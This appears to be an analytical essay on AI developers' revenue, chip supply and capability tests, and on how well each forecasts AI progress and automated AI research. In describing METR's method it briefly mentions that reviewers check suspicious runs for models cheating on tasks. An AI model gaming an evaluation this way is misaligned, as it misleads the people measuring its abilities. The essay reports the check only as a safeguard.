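The usual reply, which good evidence supports, is that the chips are in use and customers want more of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, says that demand continues to exceed supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rental prices are stronger evidence than usage, because companies can keep chips busy by giving tokens away. The hourly price of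 renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic was still paying a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter.

This shows that the data centers are not standing empty, but the Bank was warning about something else. The telecom glut also followed a shortage, and in 2030 Anthropic will still be paying for capacity it has already ordered. Some of the demand for chips comes from developers spending investors' money to train models. That demand could fall quickly if investors became more cautious, even if customers kept buying tokens.

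### How Epoch AI estimates computing capacity

Dollar figures don't show how much computing the money buys. Epoch AI estimates this in units called H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the conversion compares how many basic 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed / H100's peak speed)

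One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million.

The number of chips is harder to estimate, since most companies don't publish it. For Nvidia and its rival AMD, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue and divides it among chip models, according to its *Methodology*. For example, $50 billion in sales of one chip at an assumed average price of $40,000 implies 1.25 million chips. If the average price was actually $50,000, the company sold only 1 million, and the estimate is 25% too high. Most of Epoch AI's ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, partly because Nvidia has disclosed some shipments, and least confident in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium.

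The Nvidia estimates are based on revenue, so they don't independently confirm it. They also count delivered chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Three more years at the 2023 rate would have raised quarterly sales 216-fold, while three years at the later rate would raise them about 16-fold. Growth in internet traffic slowed in much the same way after 1996.

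Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that any slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. By contrast, Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

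The 2.5-fold growth in computing power is roughly what we would expect from higher spending and better chips. Capital spending at the large cloud companies was rising by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together give growth of about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). Most of the increase therefore came from higher spending and would be hard to sustain if investors stopped funding it.

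In November, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI agents, which is closer to what customers buy than raw computing power is. The world's capacity to run agents grew an estimated 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If both estimates are right, each unit of computing power could run almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. The number of tokens that companies can sell may therefore grow much faster than chip sales, which makes both supply and price harder to forecast.

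### From revenue to compute to better models

Revenue, investment and computing power can reinforce one another. A developer with growing sales can raise money, rent more chips, train a better model and sell more. Each step takes time:

1. Sales growth brings in funding within weeks or months. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, after several months of very fast growth.
2. Negotiating for capacity can take months, though Anthropic signed expansions with both Amazon and Google in April alone.
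3. A new data center takes longest. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Renting an existing one is faster but can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025.
4. Installing delivered chips took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.
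5. Training and testing a new model takes further months.
6. Customers adopt a good model quickly, as the age of the models behind most of Anthropic's revenue suggests.

The whole loop might take less than a year with rented capacity, but two to three years if someone has to build the data center first. Much of the capacity that opened in 2026 therefore reflects decisions from 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic's run rate had reached $10 billion. Contracts signed in late 2026 rest on forecasts of what AI will be able to do and what people will pay for it in 2028 and later.

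The loop can also weaken at any step. Investors may refuse to fund another round, or a larger model may not improve enough for customers to spend more, as reportedly happened with GPT-6.2. Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Over a longer period it could be, since AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require AI capital spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

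Spending is better evidence of what buyers expect than of what AI can do. The people signing the contracts have seen unreleased models and daily sales, and their companies lose money if they are wrong, so their expectations deserve some weight. But OpenAI's executives had the same information and incentives in the fall of 2026 and still expected too much. Spending can also rise without any improvement in the models, because companies may order capacity for fear of losing customers to a rival that has more of it, or to serve more users with models they already have.

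## Forecasts of AI progress that use revenue

Some researchers use revenue to estimate when AI will be able to do most of the work people do now. They reason that customers pay for what a model can do, so if revenue keeps multiplying, AI must be taking on a growing share of the economy's work.

### Six more triplings

In August 2026 You and Bye added up the run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI. The total had tripled in 2024, grown more than fourfold in 2025, and then grown 3.5-fold in under eight months, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion. They calculated that if the total tripled every year from then on, it would match the current size of the world economy in about six years.

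If R is today's run rate, W the target and g the growth factor, the time needed is:

Years = ln(W/R) / ln g

Taking W as $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, gives ln(952)/ln 3, or 6.2 years, which would be late 2032.

You and Bye called this calculation very naive and did not offer it as a forecast. They argued that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the whole economy, so each further year of tripling is important evidence. They also noted that growth might already be slowing, since the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but then took about four months to double again. However, they thought the dates and amounts were too uncertain to take this literally.

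Revenue also differs from economic output. Output counts only the value each business adds, whereas companies' revenues overlap when one buys from another. You and Bye set this problem aside because an industry with more than $10 trillion of annual revenue would transform the world in any case. Even the market size Anthropic pitches to investors is well below $100 trillion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026).

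### Better models or wider adoption

How long the growth lasts depends partly on where it comes from. You and Bye distinguish progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, meaning that more people use what models can already do. If a law firm has given an AI tool to 100 of its 1,000 lawyers, diffusion can increase its spending at most tenfold. Progress can keep raising revenue as long as models improve.

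The two are hard to separate because a better model can start a new wave of adoption. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents set off a similar burst of growth when they became good enough in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On that view, growth will fade once most programmers who want agents have them, unless models pass another threshold, such as handling large projects or automating office work outside software.

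Revenue growth rates give little early warning that adoption will level off. In the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Revenue that initially triples each year still grows at a 2.7-fold annual pace at 10% of its ceiling, and at a 1.7-fold pace at the halfway point. Few analysts could distinguish 2.7-fold from threefold growth using irregular company announcements, but revenue at 10% of its ceiling can grow only another tenfold.

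Because of diffusion, revenue can also keep rising after models stop improving. You and Bye thought that if the combined run rate passed $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry. In that case, revenue growth after August 2027 would not be evidence of new capabilities.

By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. The total of about $131 billion was 25% above the August figure of $105 billion. Anthropic's part of the August figure dates from the end of July. If the whole figure does, the combined run rate grew over the next three months at a pace of about 2.4x a year, compared with almost 6x a year over the first ten months of 2026.

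### Errors in the level and errors in growth

In September 2026 OpenAI's backers heard a figure of $70 billion that was 40% higher than its net run rate of $50 billion. Suppose that the whole $105 billion total were too high by the same proportion, so that the correct figure was $75 billion. The table shows how long each would take to reach $100 trillion:

| Growth factor | From $105 billion | From $75 billion | Delay from the lower start |
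|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.9 years | 5.2 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 6.2 years | 6.5 years | under 4 months |
| 2 | 9.9 years | 10.4 years | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 16.9 years | 17.7 years | 10 months |

If revenue triples each year, a 40% error in the starting run-rate has little effect on a forecast because revenue grows by that much in less than four months. Errors in the growth factor compound every year. If revenue doubles each year instead of tripling, the date when it reaches the forecast level moves from about six years away to about ten. Even a growth factor of 2.7 instead of 3 delays that date by eight months, twice the delay from the 40% error.

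Two published projections of when AI revenue will reach $100 trillion show how much the date depends on the assumed growth rate. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, started from about $20 billion of combined revenue, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. You and Bye started eight months later with five times as much revenue, but their date is almost a year later because they assumed 3-fold annual growth.

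A constant bias is therefore fairly harmless for this purpose. A company that always counts gross revenue overstates its level but not its growth. The trouble comes when the definition changes partway through a series. Suppose that a company's net run rate doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion in a year and that its gross run rate is always 40% higher:

| Method | Last year | This year | Apparent growth factor | Time to $100 trillion |
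|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net in both years | $50 billion | $100 billion | 2 | 10.0 years |
| Gross in both years | $70 billion | $140 billion | 2 | 9.5 years |
| Net last year, gross this year | $50 billion | $140 billion | 2.8 | 6.4 years |

Counting gross revenue throughout moves the date by six months, but switching to gross revenue between the two figures moves it by more than three and a half years. The error is larger when the figures are closer together. If they were three months apart, the switch would multiply the annualized growth factor by 1.4⁴, or about 3.8.

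OpenAI's September figures could easily have caused this mistake. Its run rate was about $28 billion at the end of June. Adding the $70 billion to that series would have implied growth of almost 40-fold a year, whereas the like-for-like figures implied about tenfold.

The correction then led to the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news page on a site that tracks AI predictions, relayed a TechCrunch headline that OpenAI's revenue was "$20 billion less than previously projected" and described this as evidence of a gap between hype and actual revenue. But the $70 billion figure was not a projection. According to OpenAI, it covered the same month's sales as the lower figure but included partners' shares.

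### How long fast growth usually lasts

These forecasts depend heavily on the growth factor, so it helps to know how long other companies have kept growing fast. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) measured growth at US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, covering about 2,900 companies in an average year. The table gives their annual rates of sales growth. "Large" companies are those in roughly the top fifth by market value.

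| | Over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median company | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 98th percentile, all companies | 122% | 41% | 28% |
| 98th percentile, large companies | 48% | 28% | 22% |

Tripling every year means growing 200% a year. A company at the 98th percentile over five years multiplied its sales about 5.5-fold, while five years of tripling would multiply them 243-fold. If anything, the percentile figures overstate growth, because they exclude companies that failed or disappeared and treat dividends as reinvested. But they are measured per share, so they understate the growth of companies that fund it by issuing new shares.

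Chan and colleagues did find some persistence in sales growth. On average, 6.3% of surviving companies beat the median growth rate five years in a row, twice as many as would be expected by chance. For profits, the share was no higher than chance. They suggested that a company can keep sales growing by discounting or opening new markets, at the expense of its margins. The sales result supports extrapolating revenue only weakly, because beating a median growth rate of about 10% is far easier than tripling revenue.

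The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin recommends treating such base rates as a starting point. In an essay published by Eaton Vance, he begins with the share of similar companies that achieved a given growth rate and updates it with Bayes' rule as results arrive:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

Suppose that 10% of comparable companies double their revenue in the first year, 4% do so in both of the first two years, and 1% do so in all of the first five. A company then starts with a 1% chance of doubling its revenue in all five years. That chance rises to 1/10, or 10%, after one year of doubling and to 1/4, or 25%, after two. Even then, the company is three times as likely to miss a doubling in the next three years as to achieve all of them.

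Mauboussin's example is OpenAI, which in the fall of 2025 projected revenue of $145 billion for 2029. Reaching that from $3.7 billion in 2024 would take growth of 108% a year. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in 2026, well ahead of the roughly $16 billion that steady growth at that rate would have produced. From there it would need to grow 61% a year for three more years, which is still more than twice the 98th percentile of annual growth for large companies over five years.

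Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* identifies companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and the median growth factor over that range was 1.3 a year. But an average over the whole range can hide a short period of much faster growth, as with Nvidia, whose revenue started at about $28 billion and slightly more than doubled in each of two consecutive years.

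### Have AI companies already broken the pattern?

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have broken the usual pattern, in which companies with billions of dollars in revenue don't grow more than 100% a year. In 2025 a skeptic could explain Anthropic's growth of about 800% as a small company catching up with a larger one. That explanation became much less convincing when Anthropic tripled its run rate in one quarter of 2026.

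The accounts strongly support this reply. Anthropic sold $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and nothing in the historical tables comes close. Nvidia is further evidence that size alone doesn't prevent fast growth, because its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, from an annual pace of about $230 billion. (Much of that money came from the same AI boom, so the two cases aren't independent.)

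But breaking the pattern for two or three years doesn't guarantee breaking it for nine. Companies' growth slows because they run out of new customers and competitors copy them or cut prices, and both pressures apply to AI. Anthropic's growth had already slowed sharply by late summer, and OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November. The same essay warned that it would be "stupid" to project Anthropic's record quarter over the whole year, which would have put its run rate at about $800 billion.

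Almost no earlier company resembles these two, so the base rates are a poor guide to the next year, though a better guide to the next six years. Another year or two of doubling would fit the recent evidence. Tripling every year for six more years would require growth to stay near its 2024 rate while revenue became more than 700 times larger.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses revenue more indirectly. Its model forecasts when AI will fully automate coding at a leading developer, and then how quickly AI will take over the rest of AI research. The project defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

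The forecasting model centers on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for better training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The forecasters convert this into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. They put the best AI models at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year.

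The forecasters still have to decide how high the index must be for an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue as one way to estimate this. If E is the index and R the leading developer's run rate, with E₀ and R₀ their current values, then:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/k)

Here k is the number of index points that correspond to a tenfold rise in revenue. So far k has been about 15, so if the index rises 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold each year. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue growth to slow, and their median annual growth factor is between 5 and 7. If the index still rises 15 points a year, a growth factor of 6 makes k about 19.

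They then guess what the leading developer's revenue will be when coding is fully automated and solve the equation for E. For example, if the current run rate is $65 billion and the guess is $650 billion, the index would have to reach about 180, which would take 1.3 years at the current pace. A guess of $2 trillion would raise the index to 190 and the time to 1.9 years. If revenue grew threefold a year, the same guesses would give 2.1 and 3.1 years.

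The full model projects the growth of computing power and research staff instead of assuming a steady 15 points a year, and it adds the speed-up from AI doing some of the work. For the period after coding is automated, it simulates, without using revenue, how fast AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

The revenue guess is the weakest input. Nobody knows how much a developer will be earning when its coding is fully automated, and the model that automates it could be one the developer hasn't released to customers. Lifland and colleagues also point out that revenue depends on how much computing a developer devotes to customers and what margin it charges. A developer that moved chips from training to serving customers could increase its revenue with no change in capability.

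They gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Coding uplift is closer than revenue to what the model is meant to predict, but it is no more certain. A study by the independent evaluator METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated their own at 4.

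Their third method, based on time horizons, gave a similar date to the other two, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if the methods were independent, but all three feed into the same projections of compute, and the same people chose the inputs. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results first.

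The final forecasts, which assume no deliberate slowdown, still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Three months later the group moved its forecasts much earlier, for reasons that had little to do with revenue. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that even their most aggressive model had given this much AI-driven acceleration less than a 4% chance. They now expected AI that could replace all human AI researchers to arrive during 2027. None of the simple methods they listed used revenue, and OpenAI's run rate was flat that month.

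### The revenue path in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence. They included numbers so that readers could check the scenario against events. The table compares OpenBrain's run rate with that of the leading real company. The first row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the predicted figure in the second row comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

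| Date | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| September 2026 | $38 billion | about $71 billion (Anthropic) |

Even OpenAI, which was behind Anthropic by September and reported a net figure, was about a third above the scenario's path. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of *AI 2027*, had thought OpenAI could reasonably reach $100 billion by mid-2027. If Anthropic kept growing at its July-to-October rate, it would pass $100 billion around the end of January.

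Most of the scenario's other measures progressed more slowly than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the August update raised this to between 70% and 90%. The best score on a coding test called SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind the prediction, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

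Revenue was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but by most of its authors' measures AI progress was slower than predicted. A reader who had judged the scenario by sales alone would have concluded that progress was faster than predicted.

In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a skeptic argued that the $34.5 billion in revenue Anthropic expected for 2027 was far too small for a company about to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Anthropic's sales almost reached that total in the first nine months of 2026. This removes the skeptic's evidence, but it doesn't show that AGI is near, because nobody has established how much revenue should precede it.

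### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggested that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

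The table shows Todd's main revenue and mathematics results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: combined OpenAI and Anthropic run rate | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd: revenue of the leading developers | $225 billion | about $131 billion for the two companies at the end of October |
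| Todd: best score on FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September |

The superforecasters' revenue forecast was too low, but it was bold by historical standards. They expected the combined run rate to triple during 2026, from about $30 billion at the start of the year. Todd's forecast amounted to 7.5-fold growth, the annual pace that You and Bye found for the period up to August. Revenue could have reached $225 billion if that pace had lasted, but it would now have to rise by about 70% in the last two months of the year to get there.

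Company leaders were too cautious about revenue in 2025. The Information reported in July of that year that OpenAI and Anthropic optimistically projected combined revenue of $85 billion for 2027. If fourth-quarter sales hold at their recent pace, the two companies will take in about $88 billion in 2026, a year earlier than projected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later raised the possibility of $100 billion for OpenAI alone in 2027, according to Fortune (2025). Starting from a run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would now need to increase its run rate about 3.5-fold during 2027 to take in that much.

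The mathematics forecasts were much further off. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters were too cautious in 2025 and 2026, but not that they are always too cautious. The questions cover one boom, and many of the misses had the same cause. Todd explained that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who forecast this way would have been too low on most questions at once.

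His own errors went in opposite directions. He predicted a FrontierMath score about a third of the actual one, but his revenue forecast now looks far too high. If revenue closely tracked capability, we would expect him to have underestimated revenue too.

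## Weighing revenue against capability tests

Sales figures and capability tests diverged in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November update for the evaluator METR, found that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

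OpenAI's newest model showed the same divergence on a smaller scale. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Sixteen days later, the Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2 for OpenAI's weak sales. Forlini reported that one early tester "genuinely hated" aspects of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but loved GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

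An overall ranking can hide such differences. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. A bank that needs an assistant to decline questions rather than guess may care more about the guessing rate than about the ranking.

However, the divergence had begun only a few months earlier. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold, close to the tenfold annual growth in task length.

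### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages their successful times for each task, or uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable times.
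2. The model attempts each task six times with the help of software tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Those hours measure how long the tasks take a person, and a model usually finishes much faster. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a model doesn't have an even chance at every 27-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

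The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error equals only about four months of progress.

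As with run rates, a constant bias has little effect on the estimated growth rate, but a changing bias can distort it a lot. If METR's contractors were more skilled on the hardest tasks, the estimated doubling time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### What the tests leave out

A 50% chance of success is too low for much paid work. In January, METR (2026) noted that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Epoch AI reported that an early-2025 horizon of one hour shrank to about 15 minutes at 80% reliability. A simple curve passes through both points. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the time a person needs, then:

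P(success) = h / (h + t)

Solving for t gives the longest task a model can complete at each level of reliability:

| Required success rate | Model with a 1-hour horizon | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 27 hours |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 6.8 hours |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 16 minutes |

The right-hand column assumes that the curve has kept its shape. Nobody has measured the values in the bottom row, because METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths. If 2% of those tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

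Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, while much office work doesn't. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

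Epoch AI found that an earlier speed-up in AI progress was mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. It warned that progress in other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from test scores with data OpenAI and Google released on their employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, the projection for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the gap was smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

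Impossible requests could explain much of this gap. Suppose 19% of employees' requests are impossible for any model, perhaps because vital information is missing. The model must then succeed at nearly all the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon shrinks 20-fold on the curve above. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Impossible requests don't explain this as easily, because a constant share of them would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. But employees may have given the models harder requests as the models improved, which could make the growth look slower.

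Time horizons also leave out cost. Suppose that a person can do a task for H dollars. A company instead tries a model first, at a cost of c for the attempt and k for checking the result, and has the person do the task if the model fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, the company saves money when:

p × H > c + k

If an attempt at a $400 task costs $30 and checking the result costs $100, the model has to succeed at least 33% of the time to break even. If the result is hard to judge and checking costs $300, the threshold rises to 83%. A test with automatic scoring has almost no checking cost, so a model can do very well on it and still not be worth buying for similar work that people must review.

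Task length is also a poor guide to value. According to METR's January note, OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate.

Tests lose precision once models can do nearly all the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said in February that models had nearly exhausted even its expanded set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate depended heavily on the few remaining hard tasks, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting its statistical method had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The new tasks in the November update were meant to solve this problem,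 but faster progress will also exhaust them sooner.

### What revenue leaves out

Revenue avoids some of these problems. It has no maximum score, and customers consider reliability, cost and the effort of checking the model's work before they pay. It also has a consistent unit. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra unit means the same increase. By that standard, a doubled time horizon doesn't show that a model is twice as capable. Ten million dollars of sales is always twice five million, although sales measure what customers paid rather than what the model can do.

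Price cuts, chip shortages and free use can all cause revenue and capability to change at different rates, as earlier sections explained. Models that a developer keeps for its own research add nothing to revenue, and may reduce it if they use chips that could have served customers.

One company's sales also depend heavily on its rivals. The table uses the run rates from earlier sections and assumes that OpenAI's stayed level through October:

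| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| August (Anthropic's figure is for the end of July) | $65 billion | about $40 billion | about $105 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion | about $121 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | about $50 billion | about $131 billion |

OpenAI grew faster in late summer and Anthropic in October, while their combined figure rose throughout. Some customers probably moved between them, though the totals can't prove it. Besides Anthropic's disappointing models, Mowshowitz mentioned an earlier version of Astra that had impressed users and concern about how Fable retained customers' data. These factors would only affect which company customers paid, and wouldn't imply that AI as a whole had stopped improving.

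### From more code to more software

Even when customers pay for AI and use it heavily, their output may grow much less than their use of it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that coding takes a share s of the time behind each release, and that AI makes coding u times as fast while design, testing and approval take as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of:

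1 / (1 − s + s/u)

Treating a 180% increase in activity as a coding speedup gives u = 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding originally took about 36% of the time. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56% from their original level unless the other steps also got faster. This estimate is rough because more activity isn't the same as faster coding, and 180% was the top of the range.

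The extra code isn't necessarily bad. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But these figures also measure work done inside a company, not what its customers gained.

METR's experiments show how much the choice of task matters. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result was easy to measure because everyone had the same goal. METR's randomized trials of everyday work had become unreliable by February because some developers refused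 to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

A model developer can profit for a while when activity grows faster than output, because it charges for the tokens behind the 180% increase in activity whether or not they lead to a release. Customers who see only 30% more releases may eventually cut their AI budgets, so revenue could first overstate AI's economic effect and then fall even as the models improve.

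### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

The gap between code and releases fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by human and organizational change. In their example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, and ask how regulators could speed up drug testing.

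On this view, revenue could lag far behind test scores for years even if both were accurate measures. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do their own research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The opposing argument is that AI research can speed up before customers notice. A developer doesn't need hospitals or regulators to change before it uses its own models. Its researchers can adopt a new model months before release, and this internal use brings in no revenue. If AI then produces better AI, capability could advance a long way while sales figures still reflect older models and customers who are slow to adopt new ones.

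The best evidence for this is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on released and unreleased models. Their estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

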